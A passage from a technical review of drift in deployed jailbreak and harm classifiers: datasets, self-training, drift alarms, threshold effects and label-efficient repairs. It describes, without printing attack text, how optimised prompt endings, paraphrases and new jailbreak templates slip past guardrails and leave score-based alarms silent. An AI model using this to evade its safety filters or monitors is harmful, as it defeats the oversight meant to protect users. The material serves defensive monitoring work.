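The benign queries are real requests to a chatbot, with their original dates. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from a collection of forum posts, which the team relabelled by hand because many of the existing labels were unsuitable. The team simulated the other 3,000 using 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. For each day, they drew ten templates, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and added a different harmful request to each. The dates of these simulated jailbreaks therefore show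 when a template was popular on one website, which may differ from when people used it.

Piet and colleagues trained a detector, a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. At an over-blocking rate of 0.1%, its missed-harm rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

They then tried *self-training*. Each week, the current detector labeled all the new prompts, and the team added them to the training data for the next week's detector as if the labels were correct. No person labeled anything after the first month. Averaged over the whole test period, self-training cut the missed-harm rate from about 4% to 0.3%, with over-blocking again at 0.1%. Retraining on correct labels for every prompt gave the same 0.3%.

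Self-training worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's new prompts were similar enough to the old ones for the detector to label almost all of them correctly, and training on them prepared it for the following week. When the detector started out weaker, its labels were less reliable. The table shows missed-harm rates at 1% over-blocking for the main set-up and five variations.

| Set-up | No retraining | Retraining on its own labels | Retraining on correct labels |
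|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial data, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial data, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Only the half of the data the detector was least sure about | 2.0% | 2.2% | not measured |
| A model one third the size | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| The full-size model, training only a final layer | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

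In four of the five variations, the self-trained detector missed more than the unchanged one. Some of these differences may be noise, because Piet and colleagues ran each variation only once, and the unchanged detector's result in the main experiment had a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The effect of self-training also depends on the threshold. At 0.3% over-blocking, weekly self-training reduced the missed-harm rate from 4.5% to 2.7% for the detector that started with one week of data. The correct labels helped in every case where the team tried them.

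Self-training fails on a wholly new attack. If the detector does not recognise the attack at all, it labels the prompts as harmless and is then trained on those labels. Piet and colleagues tested the self-trained detector on two families of computer-generated attacks that were not in the dataset. Among prompts that drew a harmful reply from the model, the detector caught 10% of one family and 14% of the other.

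A second method, *active monitoring*, caught 51% and 79% of the same prompts. When a prompt produces a harmful reply, this method replaces the harmful request in it with ten others and checks whether the model answers those as well. It needs no training and detects a jailbreak by its effect instead of its wording. On the main dataset, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that worked, at 1% over-blocking, so it was less accurate than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks. The team suggests using it to flag new kinds of attack for an analyst.

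These results mostly concern one of the causes described above, new kinds of input. Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label for a prompt never changes, which rules out changes in policy. They also assume that attackers neither know about the detector nor try to evade it. People who test their prompts against the live filter would probably make it decline faster. The data are from 2023, and every jailbreak is a single message, while real attackers can spread a request over a long conversation.

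The repeated templates also make the dataset less varied than its size suggests. A month contains roughly 390 jailbreaks, so a missed-harm rate of 5.5% is about 21 prompts, which could include many copies of one or two popular templates. The decline is probably real, but data from another ten months could well give a rate of 2% or 15%.

### A million prompts a day

The table shows what the rise would mean for a large service that receives a million prompts a day, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are harmful. It uses the error rates of the unchanged detector.

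| Per day | At release | Nine months later |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-harm rate | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Harmful prompts missed | 10 | 275 |
| Harmless prompts blocked, at 0.1% | 995 | 995 |
| All prompts blocked | 5,985 | 5,720 |
| Accuracy over all prompts | 99.90% | 99.87% |

The service misses 27 times as much harm as before, but its accuracy falls by only 0.03 percentage points. The number of blocked prompts falls by 4%. Sandoval and Topcu observe that harm the classifier misses adds nothing to this count. The count would fall by the same amount if the share of harmful prompts dropped from 0.5% to 0.47%, so a dashboard that counts blocks cannot distinguish a failing classifier from a small drop in the harmful share.

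If self-training kept the missed-harm rate at 0.3%, the service would miss 15 harmful prompts a day. Even at an over-blocking rate of 0.1%, it would still block about 1,000 harmless prompts a day. At 1%, it would block nearly 10,000, about twice the number of harmful prompts it receives.

### Newer evidence

Dated measurements from live guardrails are still rare. One comes from the security company Sangfor, which put a guardrail into service on 30 March 2026. According to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), monitoring between April and June flagged threats that were getting past it. The study selected six: three new ways of disguising a request and three harmful subjects that the guardrail had not covered, such as help with gambling. The study does not show how much the overall missed-harm rate rose, because it picked out particular threats, and the three uncovered subjects may have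 been gaps from the first day.

Researchers have studied this decline for longer in hate speech detection. *HALTT* (2026) summarises earlier studies that consistently found sharp drops in performance when classifiers judged text written long before or after their training data. Most of those studies used older kinds of model. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested 20 large language models on hate speech as the language changes, because ordinary benchmarks contain text from a single period.

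*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) found a pattern similar to Piet and colleagues' results, but outside safety. It used a classifier to predict which Stack Exchange questions would attract engagement. The classifier's performance declined gradually when it was trained only once, but recovered with a clear jump each time it was retrained, every quarter, on all the data so far. Forum users are not trying to evade such a classifier, so this is evidence only about the effects of changing subjects and habits.

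Much of the other recent work simulates drift. Sandoval and Topcu trained their correction method without ten categories of harm, then mixed each category into the traffic in growing amounts. Like Sandoval and Topcu, Qian and colleagues cite *JailbreaksOverTime* for the claim that detectors get worse once deployed. The claim is plausible and fits the hate speech studies, but for jailbreak detectors it still depends heavily on one dataset from 2023.

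### Splitting the data by date

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle all the labelled examples and hold some back for testing. This hides any decline over time, because the training and test examples come from the same months. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) uses the term *temporal bias* for training on examples later than those in the test, and argues that any claim about future performance requires a split by date. If a dataset was collected at a single moment, no method of splitting it can reveal drift.

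In *JailbreaksOverTime*, each of the 76 templates appears about 39 times on average. A random split would put copies of almost every template in both the training and the test data, so the detector could score well by memorizing them. The split by date reduces this problem, but a template that stays popular for months still appears on both sides. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a stricter test, leaving out one type of attack at a time and training on all the others. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites research in which detectors scored several points higher on ordinary splits than on a dataset left out of training.

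*Drift Happens* (2026) arranges the results in a grid. Each row is a classifier trained on data up to a certain date, and each column is a test period. A row shows how one classifier's performance changes as its training data age. Comparing classifiers within a column helps explain the change. If the classifier trained up to March does badly on July's traffic but the one trained up to June does well, the older classifier has gone out of date. If both do badly, July's traffic may be harder.

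Two further tests help separate the causes. Running the current guardrail on the original test set shows whether its own behaviour has changed. Labelling one old sample under the old and new policies shows how many errors come from the policy change alone.

### Holding the over-blocking rate fixed

A missed-harm rate means little without the matching over-blocking rate, which can change even when the threshold stays the same. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied methods for detecting jailbreaks from a model's internal signals. They set one detector's threshold to block 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from a curated collection. On real users' prompts, the same threshold blocked 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless ones, depending on the host model.

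With Llama-2 as the host model, the detector caught 96.5% of attacks on average at this threshold but blocked 23.6% of harmless prompts. When the team reset the threshold using real users' prompts, the detector blocked 5.4% of harmless prompts and caught 57.0% of attacks. A deployer who compared 96.5% in one month with 57.0% in the next would think the detector had become much worse, although only the threshold had changed.

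Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A high AUROC can hide a serious failure. Tehabsim and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of attacks on Llama-3, but the detector caught only 0.2% of those attacks when they set the threshold for 5% over-blocking. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but almost never higher than the top 5%. Small changes in the threshold can also have large effects. For the same family on Llama-2, detection rose from 11.4% to 100% as over-blocking rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

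A deployer needs two sets of figures for each period. The first is the missed-harm rate and the over-blocking rate at the threshold in use, which show what users experienced. The second is the missed-harm rate after adjusting the threshold to give the same over-blocking rate in every period, which shows whether the classifier has become worse at telling harmful content from harmless content. If only the first set has changed, a new threshold may be enough.

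### Reporting each category of harm

An average can hide a category that the classifier misses completely. If 2% of harmful prompts concern a new kind of scam and the classifier starts to miss all of them, the overall missed-harm rate rises by at most 2 percentage points. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests at 5% over-blocking, 11 of 16 combinations of detector and host model caught less than a fifth of the attacks in at least one large family, despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more for that family.

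The overall miss rate can rise even when the classifier has not become worse in any category. Suppose it misses 2% of harmful requests about scams and 10% of those about weapons. If weapons make up a tenth of harmful traffic and scams make up the rest, it misses 2.8% overall. If the weapons share grows to four tenths, it misses 5.2%. Retraining might still be worthwhile, even though the miss rate within each category is unchanged.

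### Uncertainty from small samples

Harmful prompts are rare, so even a large sample of traffic contains few of them. The table assumes that 0.5% of traffic is harmful and shows how precisely a deployer could measure a missed-harm rate of about 5.5% by labelling randomly chosen prompts. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95% of samples.

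| Prompts labelled | Harmful prompts among them | Missed by the classifier | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 20 | 1 | 0.9% to 24% |
| 40,000 | 200 | 11 | 3.1% to 9.6% |
| 200,000 | 1,000 | 55 | 4.2% to 7.1% |

The smallest sample suggests that the rate has risen from 0.2%, but it leaves the size of the rise very uncertain. Even if the classifier catches all *n* harmful prompts in a sample, the true missed-harm rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, so confirming a rate below 0.2% takes about 1,500 harmful prompts with no misses. A report on ten categories needs a sample of this kind for each one.

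These intervals assume that the prompts are independent. If many are copies of one template, the deployer should count templates rather than prompts, or at least resample whole templates when estimating the uncertainty. Tehabsim and colleagues found that all the prompts in one attack family contained the same underlying request, so they built another set with 850 different requests. They also warn that their intervals, computed by resampling the known attacks 2,000 times, do not cover attacks nobody has seen yet. The threshold is also uncertain, because one set for 5% over-blocking on 200 prompts depends on the ten highest-scoring prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone could push the true rate to about 9%.

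Labeling errors also limit what can be measured. Sandoval and Topcu used a language model to label two datasets, and its labels differed from the human labels on 7% to 8% of items. Such a model might detect a large rise in missed harm, but it cannot measure a rate of 0.2%, because most of the misses it reported could be labeling errors. People therefore have to check at least the reported misses. They also have to search the prompts the classifier let through, since the blocked ones contain no missed harm. In the million-prompt service, someone would have to read about 20,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 100 harmful ones.

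## Detecting and repairing drift when labels are scarce

Few deployers can label 20,000 prompts every time they want to check a classifier, so researchers have looked for signs of drift in unlabelled traffic and for repairs that need only a few hundred labels. All but one of the tests described here use artificial drift. The exception compares older and newer comments.

### Why missed harm leaves no trace

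When a classifier misses a harmful message, the log records it as passed, just like a harmless one, so a count of blocks can hide the failure. The classifier's average score can hide it too, because a message containing slang that wasn't in the training data may score as low as a question about delivery times. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older comments from the public Civil Comments dataset and ran it on comments from 2017. The share of all comments that were toxic but missed rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, while the share that the classifier flagged fell by 0.1 percentage points and its average toxicity score changed by less than that. Its average uncertainty rose slightly, to about a fifth of the level that would have set off an alarm.

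Conversely, many changes in traffic do not increase a model's errors, as Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) stress in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. Before Christmas, the shop might get thousands of questions about gift wrapping, which would change the distribution of scores without making the classifier less accurate. An alarm on unlabelled traffic therefore shows only that something has changed, and the lack of one does not show that the classifier is working.

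### How a sequential alarm works

Suppose the shop bases its drift alarm on the share of messages that score between 0.3 and 0.5, just below its blocking threshold. Normally 2% of messages fall in this band, and the shop wants to know quickly if the share doubles to 4%. A weekly comparison could come six days late. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every message would soon produce false alarms, because each test adds another chance of one.

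The CUSUM (cumulative sum) method is designed for this. It keeps a running total and, after every message, adds the logarithm of that message's probability at the 4% rate divided by its probability at the 2% rate.

- A message in the band adds ln(0.04 / 0.02) = 0.69.
- Any other message adds ln(0.96 / 0.98) = −0.021.

If the total falls below zero, the program resets it to zero. If it reaches a threshold *h*, the alarm sounds. At the normal rate, each message lowers the total by 0.0063 on average, so the total keeps returning to zero. At the 4% rate, each message raises it by 0.0079 on average, and it reaches a threshold of 5 after about 630 messages.

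Raising the threshold to 10 doubles the delay to about 1,260 messages but makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. These figures follow from two standard approximations in the supplement to *Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022), a physics paper. The delay grows in proportion to the threshold, *h*, while the average time between false alarms grows roughly as e^*h*. A deployer still has to trade faster detection against more false alarms. In an example in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of these methods, the alarm comes 60 samples after the change, or two months later if samples arrive daily. Reacting faster would have caused a false alarm at sample 112, well before the change at sample 500.

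The approximations also assume that messages are independent and that the normal rate stays the same. If the share in the band increases to 3% for a harmless reason, the total rises by an average of 0.0008 per message instead of falling, and will eventually trigger a false alarm.

What the program counts also matters. Amoukou and colleagues count items on which the classifier is probably wrong. They train a second model on old labelled data to estimate the first model's error on each item, choose a cut-off between large and small errors, and track the share of new items above it. The second model doesn't have to be very accurate. In tests on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still picked out 40% to 90% of the items with large errors. Usually, no more than a quarter of the items it picked had small errors.

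Their limit on false alarms depends on these wrong choices not becoming more common in new traffic. The limit doesn't guarantee that the alarm will sound when it should. If the second model has learned nothing about a new kind of harm, it may give the missed messages a low estimated error, and the count won't change.

### An alarm on the scores of four safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, by Jun Wen Leong, tests a simpler alarm that uses only scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. To compute this statistic, the program finds the share of each group at or below every possible score and takes the largest difference between the two shares. For example, if 90% of the old scores are below 0.1 but only 60% of the new ones are,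 the statistic is at least 0.3.

Leong ran the alarm 800 times, with four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each run used a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind: paraphrases of harmful prompts, prompts in mixed language, harmful passages in long texts, jailbreaks from public collections, or harmful prompts with computer-optimised endings. The alarm sounded in every run, but in 106 it sounded before the change or also sounded on a matching stream with no change. Counting only the other 694 runs as detections gives a rate of 86.8%. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm sounded an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The mean delay ranged from 23.5 prompts for one classifier on jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard 3 on mixed language.

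The paper warns that these figures measure how the alarm detected a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The streams switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, so a classifier that scored every new prompt correctly would also have set off the alarm. In the test with long texts, the program cut each text after 1,000 characters, so the classifier received only the harmless part of 200 of the 300 texts, and the alarm was responding to that.

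False alarms occurred in 2% to 9.5% of the streams without a change, depending on the classifier. Each of these streams had only 500 prompts. A service with a million prompts a day would go through 2,000 such stretches, so at the same rates it would get between 40 and 190 false alarms a day. It would have to monitor a small sample or set a much higher threshold.

When Leong added general conversation, code and creative writing to the harmless prompts, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a sample of this mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. Deployers should therefore set the threshold using their own recent traffic rather than the classifier's training data.

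A sudden switch to new prompts is also easier to detect than a small, steady stream of them. In a simulation with invented scores, the KS alarm detected the new prompts in at least 80% of runs only once they made up 20% of traffic. CUSUM reached that detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts. Even 4% is a lot, since harmful prompts of all kinds made up 0.5% of traffic in the earlier example of a large service. Two runs of CUSUM on mixed harmless traffic also gave contradictory results. In one, it raised a false alarm every time, and in the other the mixture made almost no difference.

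### Attacks that leave the scores looking normal

An attacker can optimise a prompt so that the classifier scores it as harmless, which leaves an alarm on those scores with no change to detect. Leong used 22 harmful prompts whose endings made a DeBERTa classifier, a small model trained for this task, rate them as safe. The alarm on DeBERTa's scores failed in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard, which the attack had not targeted, gave most of the same prompts high scores, but its alarm sounded in only 14 of 40 runs.

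Comparing two classifiers on each prompt worked better than watching either one's scores over time. In a larger set of 49 attacks that DeBERTa rated as safe, a large disagreement with Llama Guard exposed 37, and a disagreement with another small classifier exposed 46. Random endings of the same length caused a disagreement with Llama Guard in only 6 of 49 cases. This check needs no labels, but it requires running a second classifier and misses errors that both classifiers make. In another test, an attacker with access to the internals of two similar classifiers got both to rate the prompt as safe in 11 of 20 attempts, though some of those prompts had already fooled one of the classifiers before the attack.

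### Adjusting the verdicts without new labels

The same paper tests *conformal prediction* as a way to adapt after an alarm. The method gives each message a set of possible labels, which can contain "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. If the set contains both labels or neither, the guardrail abstains, and a person can decide. *Coverage* is the share of messages whose set contains the correct label. The method uses old labelled examples to choose a cut-off that should give 90% coverage, which works as long as new messages resemble the old ones.

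After an alarm, the program gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. To find them, it trains a simple model on the classifier's internal representations to tell old texts from new ones. An old text that looks new to this model gets a high weight.

For DeBERTa, coverage on paraphrases fell from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting brought it back to 78.5%. On attacks with optimised endings, reweighting restored only 2 percentage points. For the other three classifiers, it restored between 0 and 10 points, whatever the change. Their representations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers per text, so with only a few hundred texts, the simple model could separate old texts from new ones perfectly. Every old example then looked equally unlike the new traffic and got the same minimum weight, which had the same effect as not reweighting, and the program gave no error message.

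Compressing each representation to 32 numbers solved this problem for two large classifiers on the collected jailbreaks. Llama Guard's coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5%, and ShieldGemma's from 69.0% to 89.5%. The method failed again with 128 numbers. A maintainer who uses it should check that the weights differ.

These gains may also be less useful than they look. Leong did not measure how often the method abstained, and a guardrail that always answers "safe or unsafe" has 100% coverage but leaves every decision to a person. All the old examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the test combined new wording with a complete change in labels.

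### Selecting examples for retraining

DriftGuard, by Xin and colleagues, combines alarms with retraining. It has five kinds of monitor, which track the text itself, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, the toxicity it predicts and the toxic comments it misses. Two of these use two measurements each, and retraining starts when any of the seven measurements exceeds its limit. The table shows how much each measurement changed on Civil Comments and on DynaHate, a set of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The classifier tested on DynaHate was trained on a different dataset.

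| Measurement | Needs labels? | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between old and new text, by letter patterns | No | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Share of attacks on identity groups | Yes | +0.033, alarm | Not available |
| Average severity of such attacks | Yes | +0.031, alarm | Not available |
| Uncertainty | No | +0.007 | +0.219, alarm |
| Average toxicity score | No | −0.001 | +0.141, alarm |
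| Share flagged as toxic | No | −0.001 | +0.165, alarm |
| Toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | Yes | +0.012, alarm | +0.131, alarm |

Xin and colleagues conclude that monitors aimed at particular harms detect changes that a general comparison of texts misses. Their results on Civil Comments support this, but every monitor that raised an alarm there needed human labels. The monitors that could run on unlabelled traffic detected a change only in DynaHate, where it was drastic. For live use, they suggest replacing missing labels with delayed reviews, disagreement between models or lists of risky words, but they did not test these substitutes. Each experiment compares one old batch with one new one, so nobody knows how often seven alarm thresholds would cause a false alarm.

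After an alarm, DriftGuard selects 800 recent examples for retraining. The target mix is 35% toxic comments that the classifier scored low, 25% attacks on identity groups that the classifier is likely to miss, 25% harmless comments that it scored high, and 15% comments about which it was uncertain. The harmless comments should keep the classifier from becoming too strict. For comparison, the team retrained on 800 random comments, half of them toxic.

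| Dataset | Update | Missed-harm rate | Missed comments as a share of all comments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 15.5% | 7.7% | 81.5% |
| Civil Comments | Random examples | 15.0% | 5.0% | 82.4% |
| Civil Comments | Selected examples | 12.2% | 6.1% | 83.3% |
| DynaHate | None | 28.9% | 15.9% | 55.7% |
| DynaHate | Random examples | 18.3% | 7.9% | 58.6% |
| DynaHate | Selected examples | 14.8% | 8.1% | 60.1% |

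Xin and colleagues prefer the selected examples because they give the lowest missed-harm rate, but the published figures for random examples are inconsistent. On any test set, the share of all comments that are missed toxic ones equals the missed-harm rate multiplied by the share of comments that are toxic. The other Civil Comments rows imply that half of the comments were toxic, so a missed-harm rate of 15.0% would mean that 7.5% of all comments were missed toxic ones, not the published 5.0%. If 5.0% is correct, random examples gave a missed-harm rate of 10%, which is better than the rate for selected examples. The DynaHate figures have the same problem, so the experiment can't settle whether selection helps.

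Part of the gain over no update may also come from resetting the threshold. The team set the original classifier's threshold on old data but set the retrained classifiers' thresholds on new data, aiming to catch 85% of toxic comments. They did not test the original classifier with a threshold set on new data, which would have shown how much retraining itself added.

On DynaHate, the lower missed-harm rate came with more over-blocking. The figures imply that the classifier retrained on selected examples flagged about 71% of harmless comments, up from 63%. Flagging every comment would have given 55% accuracy, only 5 points below the retrained classifier.

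The method also needs labels for more than the 800 examples, because someone has to know which comments are toxic to find the toxic ones with low scores. For DynaHate, the team used a labelled pool of 3,000, half for selecting examples and half for setting the threshold.

### Estimating whether each verdict is wrong

Sandoval and Topcu's method, Regime-Conditional Verification, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds *probes*. These are small models that read the classifier's internal representation of a user's prompt and the reply, and estimate the probability that the classifier's verdict is wrong. If the estimate exceeds 50%, the system reverses the verdict.

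It uses separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm, a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless, and the signs of these two errors may differ. Separate probes outperformed a single shared probe in all 60 paired comparisons, by an average of 0.8 to 5.3 percentage points depending on the classifier and dataset.

The probes learn from labelled examples of the deployer's policy. In the experiments, GPT-5-Nano produced the labels by applying a written policy. *Adherence* is the share of verdicts that match these labels. The table covers three classifiers and two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. Its fourth column shows how much of the harm missed by the classifier the probes then caught.

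| Dataset | Classifier | Adherence | Missed harm caught | Over-blocking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama Guard 3 | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuard | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Beaver | 78.7% → 92.0% | 81% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| WildGuardMix | Llama Guard 3 | 92.3% → 94.3% | 35% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuardMix | WildGuard | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
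| WildGuardMix | Beaver | 89.8% → 93.3% | 55% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

Adherence rose in all six pairs, though over-blocking also rose in three. Some of the gain reflects agreement with GPT-5-Nano in particular, because the probe learns from that model's labels, including the mistaken ones. Measured against the datasets' human labels, adherence rose in four pairs and fell in two. The larger fall was for WildGuard on WildGuardMix, from 98.7% to 95.7%, but the starting figure was unusually high because WildGuard had trained on much of that dataset.

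The probes depend on access to the classifier's internals. When they had only Llama Guard's final score, they caught 22% of the missed harm on PKU-SafeRLHF instead of 70%, and 10% on WildGuardMix instead of 35%. Sandoval and Topcu explain that the classifier tends to score missed harm as confidently "safe", so the score gives little sign of an error. A deployer who rents a classifier through an API usually gets only this score.

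The probes also helped with the added policy clause described earlier, which prohibits agreeing to a harmful request. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the two classifiers that had not been trained on the clause now caught violations of it almost as often as other violations, with a gap of at most 1.8 percentage points. On WildGuardMix, the gap shrank but did not close.

### An alarm based on estimated errors

The probes' estimates can also reveal drift. If 1,000 "safe" verdicts have an average estimated error of 2%, about 20 of them should be wrong. This count is correct on average as long as the estimates are accurate for the current traffic, but drift can make them inaccurate. If 50 messages about a new scam get through and the probe gives each an estimated error of 2%, the expected number of errors rises by one, while the actual number rises by 50.

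Sandoval and Topcu count the verdicts that the probes flag as doubtful and add up the evidence much as CUSUM does. They tested the alarm on WildGuardMix traffic with Llama Guard 3 as the classifier. Each of the ten campaigns was a category of harm, such as fraud or disinformation, that they had kept out of the probes' training. In each run, one campaign's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran each campaign ten times.

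The alarm sounded in all 100 runs, when the campaign made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. At this rate of increase, about 420 of the campaign's items had arrived by then. Clean traffic triggered 14 false alarms in 90 runs of up to 19,000 items. These runs all came from a single stream, so they are weak evidence of how other harmless traffic would behave.

A KS test on the classifier's ordinary scores also detected all 100 campaigns. It raised the alarm at a median of 13.4% of traffic, about 1,200 items later, and had no false alarms in the same 90 clean runs. For many deployers, this would be the better alarm, because every false alarm requires an audit and the test needs no access to the classifier's internals. A third method counted low-confidence verdicts and gave a false alarm in all 90 clean runs. These made up 6.1% of verdicts when Sandoval and Topcu set the threshold and 7.3% in the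 clean traffic that followed.

A campaign that reaches a tenth of all traffic is very large. The test does not show whether either alarm would detect a campaign that stays at 1% of traffic, which would still be 10,000 messages a day for the service with a million prompts a day.

### How many labels a repair takes

When the alarm sounds, Sandoval and Topcu label 300 items from the current traffic and use them to update the probes. They test the result on another 300 labelled items. The update passes if, compared with before the drift, the share of harm the system catches has fallen by at most 5 percentage points and its over-blocking rate has risen by at most 5 points. If it fails, they label another 300 items and try again, up to four times. An *episode* is one such sequence from alarm to outcome, and it uses at most 1,500 labels.

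| | Up to 1,500 labels | Until the data ran out |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes repaired, of 100 | 79 | 87 |
| Repaired at the first attempt | 64 | not reported |
| Episodes not repaired | 21 | 13 |

With the 1,500-label limit, episodes used a median of 600 labels. The mean was higher, at 870, because each of the 21 failures used all 1,500. In the second version, some episodes used more than 3,000 labels, but the extra labels rarely helped. The share of harm caught changed by a median of 0.0 points between 300 labels and the maximum. In the 13 episodes that never passed, the probes had probably learned what they could from the classifier's representation.

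A "repair" here means only that the system passed the test. In 35 of the 79 repaired episodes, the updated probes caught no more harm than the old ones on the same test items, so the old probes would have passed on that measure too. The median improvement was 1.4 percentage points. The test is also imprecise. One set of 300 items contained 47 harmful ones, so each harmful item changed the share caught by about 2 points.

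The number of labels needed also depends on how common harmful items are. WildGuardMix contains many, and the simulated campaigns added more. If only 0.5% of a service's traffic is harmful, a deployer would have to label about 9,400 random items to find 47 harmful ones. The deployer can reduce this number by searching where harm is likely, for example among items on which two classifiers disagree, but can't assume that a repair will generally take 600 labels.

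Sandoval and Topcu planned to *fine-tune* the classifier (train it further on new examples) when the probes could not be repaired. They did this for one disinformation episode, after 13 repair attempts using 3,720 labels had failed. They fine-tuned Llama Guard five times on the same 480 items. Without probes, the fine-tuned classifier caught 6.3 points more harm, but four of the five versions blocked too much harmless content to pass. With updated probes, all five versions passed a larger test of 2,820 items. However, the original classifier also passed that test, with and without probes. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that its earlier failure came from the small test set, so the experiment does not show that fine-tuning was necessary.

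### When the alarm goes silent

Real campaigns follow one another, so Sandoval and Topcu also ran five chains of campaigns. After each repair, they added the latest campaign to the traffic that the alarm treats as normal, so that it would not keep setting off the alarm. The chains reached 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0 repairs, and three of them ended when a repair failed.

The other two chains each ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. In the longest chain, it was a fraud campaign, which came after four repairs had made the "normal" traffic 54% attack material. The same campaign had set off the alarm in all ten runs when it came first. In the other chain, it was a campaign about material harm, which came after three repairs. Without an alarm, nobody labels anything, so nobody can tell whether the classifier handled the campaign well or missed it.

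A deployer can guard against this by auditing a small random sample on a fixed schedule, whether or not the alarm has sounded. It can also keep a copy of the original clean traffic and, every few months, compare current scores with the scores on that copy.

Sandoval and Topcu state several other limits. They injected the drift themselves, one category at a time and on a fixed schedule, rather than testing drift from live use. They tested the alarm and the repairs with only one classifier and one dataset of single English exchanges. The results show that a few hundred labels can sometimes be enough to adapt a classifier without retraining it, but how often this works in a live guardrail is unknown.

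### From an alarm to a repair

None of these studies tests a complete sequence of repairs, but together they support starting with the repairs that take the least effort and are easiest to undo.

The first step in an audit is to check that the classifier or judge model is still producing scores. Leong found that three reasoning models, which write hidden notes before answering, gave no score for any of 100 prompts when their output was limited to 16 tokens (pieces of words). With a limit of 500, they scored nearly all of them. At the 16-token limit, a program that reads an empty answer as "safe" would have passed every prompt.

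The shop also reruns a fixed set of labelled messages. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who label text with language models, recommends doing this whenever the supplier, model version or settings change, and pausing or rolling back if reliability drops noticeably. If results on the fixed set get worse, the shop should restore the earlier version rather than retrain.

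If they have not, staff label recent messages. Some should be a random sample of what the classifier passed, to estimate how much harm it misses. Others should be messages it is more likely to have missed, such as those on which another classifier disagrees, to collect examples. The shop must keep the two groups separate when it calculates error rates. If the audit finds no increase in errors, the shop resets the alarm and takes no further action.

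A temporary rule is justified when the audit has confirmed several misses, they share something a rule can match, and waiting would do harm. For example, if the audit finds 40 requests to write fake delivery notices that all link to the same website, the shop can block links to that website the same day. Before switching the rule on, the shop runs it on recent harmless messages. If it blocks none of 1,000, its over-blocking rate is probably below 0.3%. The rule needs an expiry date because the scammers will change the link.

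**Recalibration.** The shop next checks the 40 messages' scores. Suppose 30 scored between 0.35 and 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 would catch those 30, and the shop can test the new threshold on recent harmless messages to see how many more customers it would block. If that number is acceptable, the new threshold is enough. If the shop runs the classifier itself, it can also train probes like those of Sandoval and Topcu, which can catch some of the harm that a new threshold can't.

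Now suppose 30 of the 40 scored below 0.05, as most harmless messages do. Any threshold low enough to catch them would also block most customers. Recalibration also stops helping if the probes fail on labelled messages they weren't trained on and a few hundred more labels make no difference. Before going further, the shop should repeat the test on a larger sample, because the failure in the disinformation episode disappeared when the test set grew.

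Retraining requires correct labels for the new kind of harm, examples of the older kinds, and harmless messages that resemble the new harm. The classifier's own labels are not a safe substitute, because it rated most of the fake notices harmless. The shop should compare the retrained classifier with the old one after giving both a new threshold, which the DriftGuard experiment did not do. The retrained version should catch more of the new harm at the same over-blocking rate without missing more of the old. It will need new probes and a new alarm threshold, because its scores and representations have changed. The shop can then release it in stages.

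A deployer that has changed its policy knows without an alarm that the classifier is out of date. It can immediately relabel a sample under the new policy and try recalibration. If recalibration fails, it has to correct the old training labels before retraining.

Replacing the classifier is the most disruptive step, because every threshold and rule that uses its scores then needs checking. It makes sense if retraining has failed on a test large enough to trust, or if the supplier does not allow retraining and a new threshold is not enough. The shop should test the candidate on its own recent labelled traffic rather than rely on public benchmarks. At the same over-blocking rate, the candidate should clearly outperform the best repaired version of the old classifier, including in every category where a miss would be serious.

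## Changing one part without breaking the others

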